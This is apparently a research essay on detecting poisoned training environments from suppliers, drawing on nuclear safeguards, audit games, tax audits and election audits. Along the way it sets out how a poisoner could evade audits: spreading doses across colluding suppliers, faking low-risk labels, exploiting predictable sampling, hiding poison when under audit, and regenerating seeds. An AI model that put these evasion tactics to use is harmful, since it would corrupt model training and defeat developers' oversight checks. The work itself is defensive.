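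In the uranium plant, the single-stratum figure overstates the protection by only two percentage points. A plutonium example in the same paper has four strata, and the chance of detecting a theft is at least 90.8% for any one of them alone but 84.6% in the combined worst case. Bevill and colleagues refer to a companion paper by Krieger and others on how large this gap can be. In principle, it can reach 100 percentage points. Suppose the developer audits every environment, and auditors always notice a dose of 1 or more and never notice less. A supplier with 15 environments can't hide a total dose of 20, because at least one environment would have to carry more than 1. Two such suppliers can hide it by putting two thirds of a unit in each of their 30 environments. The detection probability is therefore 100% if either supplier acts alone and zero if the poison is spread evenly over both.

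The detection probability jumps whenever the diverter needs one more item, so ordinary optimisation methods can get stuck before they find the worst combination. Bevill and colleagues divided each stratum's possible thefts into 100 steps. Trying every combination for the three uranium strata took 810,000 calculations and 15 seconds on a laptop, but the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of strata. A faster method combines two strata, keeps only the safest way for the diverter to obtain each amount, and then adds the next stratum. It gave the same answer in under 0.3 seconds, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of strata, so a developer with dozens of suppliers could use it.

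Both methods can miss a division of the theft that falls between two steps, so they slightly overstate the detection probability, which is worse for an inspector than understating it. In the plutonium example, the calculated probability fell from 90.8% to 84.6% as the steps became finer. *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability* (Annadevula and Aghara, 2022) continues this work with a method that simulates inspections for a whole facility.

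Multiplying the non-detection probabilities also assumes that the strata are independent. An example in *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) combines detection probabilities of 50% and 60% in two strata into an overall probability of 80%. Separate random draws are independent, but the auditors' mistakes may be correlated if the poisoner uses the same trick at both suppliers.

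### Environments of unequal size

Supplier B's environments probably wouldn't all have the same capacity. Suppose that 180 of them can carry a dose of 3 and 20 can carry a dose of 23. The average is still 5, so a developer that planned with the average would audit 27 of the 200 and expect a 44% chance of detection. But a poisoner who fills one large environment has only a 13.5% chance of being detected.

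The developer can correct this by putting the large environments in their own stratum. It should count their capacity as 20, since the poisoner has no use for more.

| Stratum | Environments | Audits | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 800 | 25 | 3% |
| Supplier B, small | 180 | 16 | 9% |
| Supplier B, large | 20 | 9 | 45% |

This raises the worst-case detection probability to about 45% without extra audits. The formula in effect gives each environment its own audit probability, 1 − b^(x/M), and strata are a convenient way to group environments with similar probabilities.

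*Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* starts with a case like this one, where the items' weights cluster around a few values. Norman and colleagues instead treat each item's content as random and assume that the thief empties as few items as possible. The number of falsified items and the sample size the inspectors need then vary between strata, even if the average content is the same.

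A supplier could also mislead the developer about capacity. An environment that generates tasks on demand may look small when it arrives but supply a great deal of training later. The developer can prevent this by setting a cap on each environment's share of training before drawing the sample, and using that cap as the environment's capacity.

### Suppliers that work together

One owner may control several suppliers, or the same contractor may work for more than one. When the formula's assumptions hold, every division of the poison among the suppliers carries the same risk, so these connections give the poisoner no advantage and the developer doesn't need to know about them.

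Collusion matters when auditors often miss small doses. The next table applies the S-shaped example from the previous section to suppliers with 50 environments each. The audit rate is 5% and the cap is 10 units per environment.

| Suppliers acting together | Environments available | Lowest detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 29% |
| 2 | 100 | 18% |
| 4 | 200 | 9% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

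A developer that calculated the worst case for each supplier would report 29% for each one. Dividing the 5% differently among identical suppliers wouldn't help, because colluding suppliers gain from having more environments to spread the poison across.

The IAEA faces the same difficulty when a state could combine material from several facilities. Bevill and colleagues recommend calculating the combined worst case wherever such a diversion is plausible. A cautious developer would treat all its suppliers as one when it estimates the detection probability. This will understate its protection if the suppliers are independent, but ownership records can be incomplete, and even complete ones wouldn't reveal a shared contractor.

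Colluding suppliers can also exploit a developer that responds to a find by rejecting only the guilty supplier's batch. Suppose the poisoner places a full dose of 20 with supplier A and another with supplier B, and the developer uses the 23 and 27 audits from the first example. The audits have a 44% chance of finding poison at each supplier. If the developer rejects only the batch of a supplier it has caught, the attack fails only when the audits catch both, which happens 19% of the time, compared with 44% for an attack through one supplier. If one find instead leads the developer to check all its suppliers, the second dose hurts the poisoner, because it raises the chance of at least one find to 69%.

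### Suppliers too small to sample

Some suppliers deliver only a few environments. Suppose that instead of supplier B, the developer buys from 40 small firms that deliver five environments each, again with a capacity of 5. The formula gives each firm 0.68 of an audit. Rounding this up to one would use 40 of the 50 audits and leave ten for supplier A, where the detection probability would fall to 22%. If the developer instead skipped some of the firms, a poisoner who knew which ones could put the whole dose into four environments from one of them without any risk.

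The IAEA's manual recommends about three precise measurements per stratum as a working minimum, because a single comparison provides little information. If each of 40 small suppliers were a stratum, that minimum would require about 120 audits.

A better solution is to pool the small suppliers into one stratum and draw 27 of their 200 environments at random. Each environment then has a 13.5% chance of an audit, and a poisoner who needs four environments faces a 44% chance of detection, whether those four come from one firm or several. A given firm has about an even chance of receiving no audit, but it can't know this when it decides whether to plant poison.

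The developer should draw individual environments from the pool rather than whole suppliers. Drawing five of the 40 firms and auditing everything they delivered would take only 25 audits, and the auditors would have to learn fewer firms' tools. But a poisoner who works through one firm would then have only a one-in-eight chance of being caught.

Nuclear inspectors have a stronger reason than AI developers to concentrate their work, because they have to travel to each site. Canty, Avenhaus and Stein (1988), in *The Reduced Frequency Unannounced Verification Model*, found that randomising inspections across facilities could save inspectors' effort and make safeguards less intrusive, even when measurement errors cause false alarms. A developer already has all the environments on its own computers, so spreading the audits over many suppliers should take relatively little extra effort.

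## Weighting audits by risk when the poisoner can see the weights

The allocation formula gives equal audit chances to environments that can carry equal doses, but a developer may have reasons to treat them differently. Poison in an environment that teaches a model to handle passwords could do more harm than the same amount in one that teaches it to format slides. An environment from an unknown firm may also look more suspicious than one from a long-standing supplier.

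If the poisoner knows the sampling rule, weighting audits by the damage poison could do is safer than weighting them by how likely poison is. The potential damage depends on what the environment teaches, which the poisoner can't change by reading the rule. But the poisoner chooses which environment to poison, and can pick one that the rule treats as safe. The mathematics comes from security games and tax economics. Applying it to training environments is an inference, and the environments in the examples are invented.

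### Weighting by damage

Suppose the poisoner will poison one environment. Poison in environment i does damage V_i if nobody finds it and none if an auditor does. The developer audits that environment with probability p_i, and d_i is the identification probability, so the expected damage is

V_i(1 − d_i p_i).

A poisoner who knows the rule picks the environment where this is highest, so the developer wants the highest value to be as low as possible. While one environment stands above the rest, the developer can improve matters by moving some audit probability to it from the others. It can keep doing this until every audited environment has the same expected damage, v. Therefore

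p_i = (1 − v/V_i) / d_i

for every environment with V_i above v, and p_i = 0 for the others. The developer finds v by making the probabilities add up to its number of audits. It leaves the cheaper environments alone because they are less attractive to the poisoner, even with no audits, than the audited ones.

Suppose the developer has one audit, a perfect auditor (d = 1) and three environments worth 10, 6 and 2. If the developer splits the audit probability between only the first two, then (1 − v/10) + (1 − v/6) = 1, so v = 3.75 and the audit probabilities are 62.5%, 37.5% and 0. The third environment is worth less than 3.75, so the developer is right not to audit it.

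| Sampling rule | Audit probabilities | Expected damage at the poisoner's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 6.7 |
| Always the most valuable | 100%, 0, 0 | 6 |
| In proportion to damage | 55.6%, 33.3%, 11.1% | 4.4 |
| Equal expected damage | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0 | 3.75 |

No audit rule can reduce the average damage below 3.75. If the poisoner attacks the environment worth 10 with probability 37.5% and the one worth 6 with probability 62.5%, the average damage without audits is 7.5, and auditing either environment prevents half of it. This poisoner attacks the less valuable environment more often, so a developer that shifted its audits towards wherever it had found poison would be making a mistake.

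The environment worth 2 gets some audits once the developer can run about one and a half on average, because v then falls to 2. Weak auditors also change how the audits should be divided. If they recognise poison in the most valuable environment only half the time, its audit probability rises to 91%, and v rises to about 5.5. If they recognise it only 30% of the time, the expected damage there is 7 even when an audit is certain. More audits can't reduce that figure, so the developer needs better auditors or has to drop the environment.

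All this assumes that the poisoner needs only one poisoned environment. The minimax allocation over strata applies when the poisoner has a fixed dose and can divide it among the strata.

### Audit Games and the choice of punishment

The rule above treats the developer's loss as the poisoner's gain and ignores penalties. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) drops both simplifications. The main example is again a hospital that audits access to patients' records. The hospital can audit one of n accesses, called targets. It commits to a probability for each target and to a punishment x, and an employee who knows both picks the target with the highest expected payoff. An employee caught by an audit loses x. The hospital loses an amount ax whether or not it catches anyone, because harsh punishments create a fearful workplace.

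A developer could punish a supplier by cancelling its contract or claiming damages, but might then face higher prices. Suppose that in the three-environment example a poisoner who is caught loses x, and that punishing it costs the developer 0.2x. We also make the usual assumption in these models that a poisoner who is indifferent between options chooses the one that is best for the developer.

| Punishment (x) | Environment attacked | Expected damage | Cost of punishment | Developer's total loss |
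|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worth 6 or 10 | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 2 | Worth 6 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| 3.6 | Worth 6 | 3.52 | 0.72 | 4.24 |
| 3.7 | Worth 2 | 2.00 | 0.74 | 2.74 |
| 5 | Worth 2 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| 10 | Worth 2 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 3.70 |

A mild punishment does more harm than good. When the punishment reaches about 3.7, one audit is enough to make both valuable environments less attractive to the poisoner than the low-value one, and the loss drops sharply. Increasing the punishment further has little benefit.

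The drop also makes the best punishment hard to compute. For a fixed x, the developer can assume that a particular environment is the poisoner's best choice and find the audit probabilities by linear programming, a standard and fast method. It repeats this for every environment and keeps the best answer. When x varies too, the constraints multiply x by the probabilities and standard methods no longer apply. A binary search over x can settle on the wrong value because, as in the table, the loss can have more than one low point. Trying x in small steps works, but it takes an enormous number of steps if punishment adds heavily to the developer's loss and the answer has to be precise.

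Blocki and colleagues found a way to solve this problem. At the optimum, the defender audits each of the other targets either never or just often enough to make it no more attractive than the target under attack. The unaudited targets are those worth least to the attacker, so when the targets are ranked by the attacker's gain, the cutoff between unaudited and audited targets can fall in at most n places. For each possible cutoff, the problem reduces to finding the roots of a polynomial in x. The running time grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of targets, which is acceptable in theory but slow for thousands of environments.

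The 2013 model has only one audit to assign. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows several auditors, each of whom can handle only some of the targets. A developer has the same problem if its programmers can't judge legal tasks. Protection depends on how many auditors can read the environments that the poisoner finds most attractive. In the example without punishment, a second auditor who could read only the environment worth 2 would leave the worst case at 3.75.

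The 2014 method replaces the detailed assignment of auditors with limits on groups of targets. If only three auditors can read a certain ten environments, those ten audit probabilities can't add up to more than three. The method then uses a standard theorem to convert the probabilities into a random choice among actual assignments. In a test with 200 targets and 100 auditors, this cut the computing time from 234 minutes to 81. The payoffs were random numbers, so the test measured only speed. The paper also allows a different punishment for each target, and proves that the best punishment at the target under attack is zero, since the defender wants the attacker to choose that target.

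Both models require a known number of targets. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) covers alerts that arrive in unpredictable numbers. The auditor picks a random order for the alert types and sets a maximum budget for each type. A developer whose suppliers deliver at irregular times might find this easier to run than a fixed table of probabilities.

### Weighting by likelihood

Suppose the developer has learned from past bugs that novel environments go wrong more often than established ones, which resemble environments it has already used. A batch contains 900 established and 100 novel environments. The developer can run 50 perfect audits, and the poisoner needs to poison 20 environments. The table uses the shortcut formula for the detection probability.

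| Audits of novel environments | Audits of established environments | Detection if the poison is in novel ones | Detection if the poison is in established ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Almost 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 20 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 5 | 45 | 64% | 64% |

The first rule works very well if the poisoner can only deliver novel environments, but it never catches a poisoner who can pass as established. Moving 20 audits to the established environments raises the probability of catching the second kind of poisoner to about 36%, and equal audit rates raise it to about 64%.

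How far the developer can favour novel environments depends on how hard it is to fake a low-risk label such as "established". Suppose a poisoner loses nothing if caught, and faking the label takes resources worth a fraction k of the value of a successful attack. The poisoner will fake the label if doing so reduces the detection probability by more than k. Equal audit rates are therefore best when k is zero. If k is an eighth, the developer can audit six novel environments instead of five. Only when k reaches a half can it audit 20 novel environments and 30 established ones. This gives a detection probability of 99% against a poisoner without the label, but lowers it from 64% to 49% against one who already has the label.

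Penalties weaken the label further, because a poisoner with more to lose will give up more to look safe. Suppose the poisoner gains G from success, loses L if detected, and gives up C to get the label. The label is then worth getting when it cuts the detection probability by more than C / (G + L), a threshold that falls as L rises.

### Which labels are hard to fake

A risk score could include novelty, the supplier's record and the supplier's identity. No one seems to have measured how hard each is to fake, but some are clearly harder to fake than others.

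| Low-risk label | What an outsider has to do | What a contractor at an established supplier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles earlier environments | Copy an accepted environment and alter its verifier | The same |
| Supplier has a clean record | Deliver honest work for a while, or take over a supplier that has | Nothing |
| Supplier has a verified identity | Break into the supplier's systems or get a job there | Nothing |

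Resemblance is probably the easiest to fake, because a few changed lines can turn a harmless verifier into a poisoned one. The exception is a file identical to one that auditors have already read in full. A poisoner can't have added anything since then, though the auditors may have missed poison that was already there.

A poisoner needs time to build a clean record, but the developer pays for the honest deliveries, so the delay may be the poisoner's only real loss. The record also depends on past audits. If auditors read five of a supplier's first hundred environments and found nothing, the clean record includes 95 environments that nobody checked. Of the three labels, identity is the hardest for an outsider to fake, provided that the developer verifies it instead of trusting the name on the delivery. None of this stops a contractor who already works for an established supplier, and the developer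 should ignore the score when guarding against that poisoner, who gets all three labels with almost no effort.

Tax returns offer some evidence on the value of outside verification. The US Government Accountability Office cites Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that, from 2014 to 2016, taxpayers misreported about 1% of income when employers withheld tax and reported the payments to the IRS, but about 55% of income with little or no such reporting. These kinds of income differ in other ways, so reporting may not explain the whole gap. Self-reported income categories were also unreliable, as audits would have moved an estimated 37% of taxpayers who reported a loss or no income in 2014 and 2015 to a higher category. By analogy, a developer should give little weight to a supplier's own description of its environments and more to properties the developer can measure.

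### How tax authorities combine scores with random audits

Tax authorities have used risk scores against strategic opponents for decades. The IRS scores returns with a formula called the Discriminant Function (DIF), which is meant to pick out returns that an audit would change. According to a 1986 magazine article from Caltech, the agency kept the formula secret and built it from the results of about 50,000 random audits every two or three years. These audits were so thorough that an examiner might ask a married taxpayer for the marriage certificate.

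Random audits still provide data for the score. The IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023), a chapter of its staff manual, describes better selection of returns for audit as the programme's main benefit. Examiners have to record every correction, however small, whether it favours the taxpayer or the government. Returns that need no correction matter just as much as those with large errors, because the formula has to distinguish accurate returns from inaccurate ones. Audits chosen by the score alone would show how often high-scoring returns were wrong but almost nothing about the rest, so a kind of cheating that scored low could continue unnoticed.

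The random sample has shrunk from about 46,000 people for the first study under the current programme to about 13,000 a year from 2007, according to *Closing the gap* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007). GAO reports that it will be about 4,000 returns a year for future estimates.

The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025 and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to its *Compliance presence* page (IRS, 2026). A random sample of 4,000 would equal less than 1% of that number. For tax year 2021, the most recent year closed to new audits, the IRS audited 6.6% of people who reported at least $10 million of income, 3.9% of those who reported between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9% of those who reported between $1 million and $5 million. This looks a little like weighting by damage, since more tax can go unpaid on a larger income, but the IRS doesn't claim to derive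 the rates from a game.

Newer scores are mostly out of public view as well. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs* reports that an inspection by the Treasury's tax watchdog found models that learned from current returns instead of past audits. The watchdog wanted the IRS to use audit results to monitor and improve them. Scores can also become outdated. GAO's separate review of another selection system found risk scores that the IRS had not updated since 2001.

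Random audits can't be used to train a risk score to detect cheating that examiners miss. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of individual underreporting. To correct for this, it compares examiners who audit similar returns and estimates what the best of them would have found, which raises the estimated annual loss from $145 billion to $278 billion. This correction can't account for a trick that every examiner misses. The method also generally needs at least 15 similar returns per examiner, so the smaller sample makes it harder to use. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, tried the method on its own random audits but gave up because each caseworker had handled too few.

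A developer would have far less data than any of these agencies, and sabotage should be much rarer than tax errors. GAO found that about 65% of people with income from their own business underreported it, so even a small random sample contains plenty of examples. If 20 of 1,000 environments are poisoned, 50 random audits will include one of them on average. The developer's random audits would therefore provide enough data to improve its risk score for accidental bugs long before they provided any useful data on poisoners.

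### Audit cut-offs

Economic theory seems at first to favour following the score completely. *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) compares random audits with a *cut-off rule*, under which the authority audits everyone who reports an income below some level and no one else. In its model, random audits never do better than the best cut-off rule and may do worse. If taxes and fines are fixed sums, cut-off rules are the cheapest way to get truthful reports.

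Suppose the tax rate is 30% and the cut-off is $50,000. Someone who earns $100,000 can safely report $50,000 and save $15,000 in tax, but reporting any less would bring an audit. People who earn less than $50,000 have no reason to lie, because they know they will be audited. The authority therefore audits only honest people, and it has to keep doing so because the threat of an audit stops high earners from reporting even less.

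The rule works because a taxpayer who wants to avoid an audit has to report a high income and pay tax on it. A label such as "established" requires no such payment, so a cut-off based on it gives a detection probability of zero, as in the first row of the earlier table. The nearest equivalent for environments is the cap on an environment's share of training. A supplier could get fewer audits by accepting a lower cap, but the environment could then carry less poison. A poisoner can't fake a lower cap as long as the developer enforces it.

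In later work reported in the Caltech article, Kim Border and Joel Sobel found that the most efficient system replaces the cut-off with audit probabilities that fall as reported income rises. It fines liars and, surprisingly, gives rebates to people whom an audit proves honest. Michael Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde then dropped the assumption that the authority can commit to a rule, since the IRS keeps its formula secret. In a simple version of their model, a larger share of taxpayers willing to cheat changes neither the number of audits nor the number of lies, because more auditing makes each of them lie less often. Wilde advised changing the game, for example by requiring more reports from third parties, instead of fine-tuning the audits.

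### The random floor

A developer can keep using a risk score and still limit what a poisoner gains from a low one by setting a *random floor*, a minimum audit probability for every environment, however safe it looks. The simplest way is to assign some audits at random, with an equal chance for every environment, and use the score to assign the rest.

To set the floor, the developer chooses the detection probability T that it wants if all the poison is in low-risk environments, and the smallest number r of environments that an attack would need. From the shortcut formula, the floor is

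f = (1 − (1 − T)^(1/r)) / d.

When d = 0.8 and T = 20%, which is the deterrence threshold in the basic game, the floor equals the audit rates found earlier for a whole batch. It is 1.4% if the poisoner needs 20 environments and 25% if one is enough.

The main drawback is that the developer finds fewer accidental bugs. Suppose that 5% of the 900 established environments and 30% of the 100 novel ones contain such bugs, and that auditors are again perfect.

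| Random floor | Audits left for the score | Ordinary bugs found, on average | Detection if 20 established environments carry poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 15 | 0% |
| 2% | 30 | 10.5 | 33% |
| 5% | 0 | 3.8 | 64% |

A developer that cared only about a poisoner who can get the low-risk label at will would choose 5% and stop using the score. A developer that also wants to fix its verifiers has to decide how many more bugs it would accept missing to raise its chance of catching a poisoner, and that choice doesn't follow from the theory.

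Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024) describes a 1995 congressional hearing where proposals included compensating taxpayers selected for random audits and possibly waiving any tax and penalties the audits uncovered. A developer could pay suppliers for time spent answering auditors' questions. Waiving penalties would be a mistake, because the floor is partly meant to deter poisoning.

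A floor also protects against wrong estimates of damage, which matters because the inputs to such games are "never known with certainty" (Blocki et al., 2014). In the three-environment example, the developer leaves the environment worth 2 unaudited, but it might really be worth 8 to a poisoner who knows its true value.

| Audit probability kept for the third environment | Worst-case damage if it is worth 2 | Worst-case damage if it is worth 8 |
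|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 36% | 5.1 | 5.1 |

With no floor, the mistake more than doubles the damage. With a 36% floor, the mistake makes no difference, but if the developer's estimate was right, it does worse than it would with no floor. In this example, a floor lowers the expected damage only if the chance of the mistake is above about 32%, so a developer with few audits and reasonable estimates may prefer not to use one. A floor is more useful in a large batch where the poisoner needs to poison many environments, because even a low floor gives the auditors many chances to find a poisoned one.

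The developer shouldn't conclude too much when the floor of random audits turns up no poison. Even with perfect auditors, the developer would need about 300 random audits without a find to conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the environments are poisoned. The Australian tax office combines up to three years of random audits to get a large enough sample, and a developer could do the same. But 1% of 1,000 environments is still ten, which may be as many as a poisoner needs.

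## Keeping the selection of environments unpredictable

The detection probabilities in the earlier sections hold only if the poisoner can't tell which environments the developer will audit. The developer can publish its sampling rule, which may deter some poisoners, but it has to keep the draw secret until nobody can change the environments. Election officials have developed detailed procedures for this, because anyone who knew in advance which ballots they would check could safely alter the others. The probabilities below come from ordinary sampling theory, but applying election procedures to training environments is an inference.

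### What has to stay secret

In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. If the sample doesn't give strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, they draw more ballots, up to a full hand count. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that in election audits the attacker knows the audit strategy in advance but not its random elements.

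*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) lets the adversary look at the ballots before labelling them and sorting them into batches, but the adversary must commit to those choices before the auditor makes any random choice. A supplier has much the same freedom, since it decides how to name, order and group its environments.

The selection therefore needs to stay secret only until the developer has frozen the environments, because after that a poisoner who learns the draw can't move the poison to an environment that wasn't selected. Colorado publishes its list of selected ballots on the day of the draw and then relies on sealed containers to prevent tampering.

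### Why equal audit chances are not enough

Suppose the developer numbers its 1,000 environments, picks a random starting point between 1 and 20, and audits every 20th environment from there. This method, called *systematic sampling*, selects 50 environments and gives each a 5% chance of an audit, but it can produce only 20 different samples. A poisoner who controls the numbering can poison environments 7, 27, 47 and so on, and the audit will then include either all 50 or none.

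In a *simple random sample*, every possible set of 50 environments is equally likely. The table compares the two methods for a perfect auditor (d = 1), using the shortcut formula for results that depend on chance.

| Position of the 50 poisoned environments | Detection with a systematic sample | Detection with a simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 apart | 5% | 92% |
| All in a row | 100% | 92% |
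| Random | 92% | 92% |

Systematic sampling is a reasonable way to look for accidental faults. A contractor who makes the same mistake all week will produce a run of faulty environments, and a sample of every 20th environment will include at least one from any run of 20. The method fails only against someone who deliberately places faults in the environments it skips.

The average number of poisoned environments in the sample is 2.5 in every case. A developer that only discards what it finds therefore finds just as many on average by sampling systematically. Systematic sampling is dangerous when one find would trigger a full check, because the poisoner can arrange for all the finds to fall in the same sample.

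The poisoner doesn't need to control the whole list. A supplier whose environments fill positions 401 to 600 can poison ten of them, spaced 20 apart, with a 5% chance of detection instead of 40%. The developer can prevent this by randomly shuffling the list before counting, which turns the systematic sample into a simple random one.

Auditing one whole supplier at a time, a form of *cluster sampling*, has the same weakness. In the next table, 20 suppliers have delivered 50 environments each, and a poisoner has tampered with 20 environments from one of them. Every method audits 50 of the 1,000 environments, and every environment has a 5% chance of being selected.

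| How the developer selects 50 environments | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| All 50 from one supplier | 5% |
| 10 from each of five suppliers | 25% |
| 5 from each of ten suppliers | 47% |
| 50 from the whole list | 64% |
| 2 or 3 from every supplier | 72% |

Sampling every supplier does better than a simple random sample because the auditors can't skip the poisoner's firm altogether. If the poisoner instead plants one environment with each of the 20 suppliers, the last two methods both give about 64%.

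### When part of the draw leaks

A poisoner may learn something about the draw without seeing all of it. The next table again uses 50 audits among 1,000 environments, a perfect auditor, and a poisoner who needs 20 environments and can use any of the 1,000.

| What the poisoner learns before placing the poison | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| Only the sampling rule | 64% |
| 25 of the 50 environments that will be audited | 41% |
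| 10 environments that won't be audited | 40% |
| 20 environments that won't be audited | 0% |

A poisoner who learns half of the audit list still faces a considerable risk of detection, but one who learns that 20 particular environments are exempt can poison those with no risk, even though they are only 2% of the batch. This is true whatever the average audit rate. A developer that audits 900 of the 1,000 environments has no chance of detecting the poison if the poisoner knows which 100 are exempt and poisons only those.

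An occasional leak does less harm than a permanent exemption. If the poisoner has a 10% chance of seeing the entire draw, the detection probability falls only from 64% to 58%.

Auditors can also create exemptions through the way they work. They may never open environments above a certain size, or may replace any environment that fails to load with the next one on the list. A poisoner who knows about these replacements can make the poisoned environments fail to load on an auditor's machine. The developer should therefore keep an environment out of training if the auditors drew it but couldn't open it.

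### Predictable inspections in practice

The best measurements of how people respond to a known inspection schedule come from air pollution monitoring. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring stations measure particulate pollution only every sixth day, and publishes the dates for the coming year. This is a systematic sample of days with a publicly known starting point. The agency chose a fixed cycle because random days would have cost more to administer.

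*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when the county's air had been good. There was no such gap at stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared after a station with a six-day cycle closed. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less.

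The average of 1.6% is small because most places had little to gain from cheating. The 7% is more relevant to a developer because a poisoner resembles the counties with a strong reason to respond.

The EPA Office of Inspector General later reached a similar conclusion. Its *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that pollution was about 9% higher when stations on a three-day cycle were off. But it was also about 4% higher when daily stations were off, which the published calendar can't explain, and the results for the six-day cycle were inconclusive. Air quality was worse during off periods at 35.7% of the 423 intermittent stations, compared with 3.6% of the 609 daily ones. The office did not find evidence of malice at any particular station.

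The EPA agreed to restrict access to the calendar. This may help less than choosing days at random, because anyone who can see a station operating could work out a three-day cycle within about a week.

Inspections can be predictable even if nobody announces them. American nursing homes receive surprise inspections about once a year, but *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74% take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Homes reduced staffing and other care after an inspection and increased them as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die when an inspection was unlikely.

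Gandhi and colleagues then modeled how the homes would behave under other inspection schedules. Making the dates unpredictable would save about as many lives as carrying out 10% more inspections. It would also leave regulators with 2.7% less information in an average week, because some homes would go longer without a visit. These results come from simulations, not from a real change in the schedule. A nursing home that saves money on staff is also a much less determined opponent than a saboteur.

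### Fixing, drawing and auditing in that order

A sound procedure for a batch of environments has five steps.

1. **Fix the batch.** The developer copies every environment to its own storage, including the scoring program, the data and any software the environment would otherwise download during training. It numbers the copies in a list, called a *manifest*, and computes a *hash* of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The developer also settles the sampling rule and the selection program, and gives someone outside the audit team a hash of the whole manifest.
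2. **Generate a seed.** This is the random number that determines the draw. It must not exist before the first step is complete.
3. **Select the sample.** A program attaches the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the seed and hashes each combination. It converts each result into a position in the manifest and skips repeats until it has enough environments.
4. **Audit the fixed copies.** Auditors check each copy's hash before reading it. The training system checks the hashes too, and refuses any file that doesn't match.
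5. **Publish proof of the draw.** The developer releases the seed, the program and the manifest's hash, so that anyone who has the manifest can repeat the selection.

Colorado follows a similar order by law. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires officials to publish the risk limits, which cap the chance of missing a wrong result, at least 32 days before the election. On the tenth day after the election, counties upload their ballot manifests and, where their machines can export them, the records of individual votes, all with hashes. On the thirteenth day, officials generate the seed in public and publish the list of selected ballots before midnight. When audit board members collect those ballots, they check the seals on the containers against the custody records.

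Generating the seed too early would defeat the other precautions. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) warns that an adversary who knew the seed before officials fixed the order of the ballots could make the selected ones support a false result. For audits at polling places, it suggests generating separate seeds locally once the ballots are in their final stacks. Similarly, a developer should generate a new seed for each delivery. If one seed were used all year, anyone who learned it and could predict the manifest could work out every later draw.

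Suppliers could evade audits if the auditor skipped the seed and selected every environment whose own hash ends in certain digits. Anyone could check that selection, but a supplier could also compute the hash before delivery. If the hash would lead to an audit, the supplier could add a blank line to the file and try again. At an audit rate of 5%, the first version would already escape 95% of the time.

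Auditing a fixed copy is useful only if the developer trains on the same copy. An environment that fetches tasks from the supplier's server isn't fixed, since the server could send clean tasks to auditors and poisoned ones during training. Even a fixed copy could contain code that checks the date or the machine and hides the poisoning during an audit, much as software in Volkswagen's cars reduced emissions during official tests. Auditors should look for such code and run the environment under conditions as close to training as possible.

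Auditors can also read environments that look suspicious, but *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) points out that ballots chosen for a reason don't count towards the random sample unless the draw also selects them. A developer should therefore audit suspicious environments in addition to the 50 it picks at random.

### Private seeds, public beacons and dice

The developer can generate the seed privately, take it from a *public randomness beacon* (a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals), or roll dice in front of witnesses.

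| Source of the seed | Whom others have to trust | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Private seed | The staff who generate it and everyone who can read it | The whole draw, as soon as the seed exists |
| Public beacon | The beacon's operator | Nothing before publication, unless the operator knows the number early |
| Public dice rolls | The people who roll and record, although witnesses can check them | Nothing before the roll |

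A private seed is the easiest to abuse. An insider who has poisoned 20 of the 1,000 environments can keep generating seeds until the sample of 50 misses all 20. A random sample misses them 36% of the time, so this takes fewer than three attempts on average, or about 13 if 50 environments are poisoned. The final seed looks random, and outsiders who repeat the draw will find nothing wrong.

The developer could prevent these retries by publishing a hash of the seed before the batch is final. But someone would then hold the seed while a poisoner could still change the environments.

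A beacon solves both problems if the developer names the exact time of the number it will use. If it doesn't, an insider can wait for a convenient number, which again takes about three attempts. Even with a named time, everyone with the manifest still learns the draw at the same moment as the auditors. This doesn't harm the fixed copies, but it gives a supplier time to prepare explanations for whatever the auditors may find.

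The developer can avoid this by combining the two sources. It generates a private seed, publishes the seed's hash, and fixes the batch. It then determines the draw by hashing the private seed together with a later number from the beacon. Nobody can work out the draw before the beacon publishes that number, and outsiders can't work it out until the developer reveals the private seed after the audit. The developer also can't change its seed, because the new one wouldn't match the published hash.

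*SOBA* (2011), a proposal for election audits, lets observers and officials contribute to the seed together. When they do, everyone should commit to a contribution before anyone reveals one. Otherwise the last person to reveal can try different values until the sample is convenient, as the insider with a private seed could.

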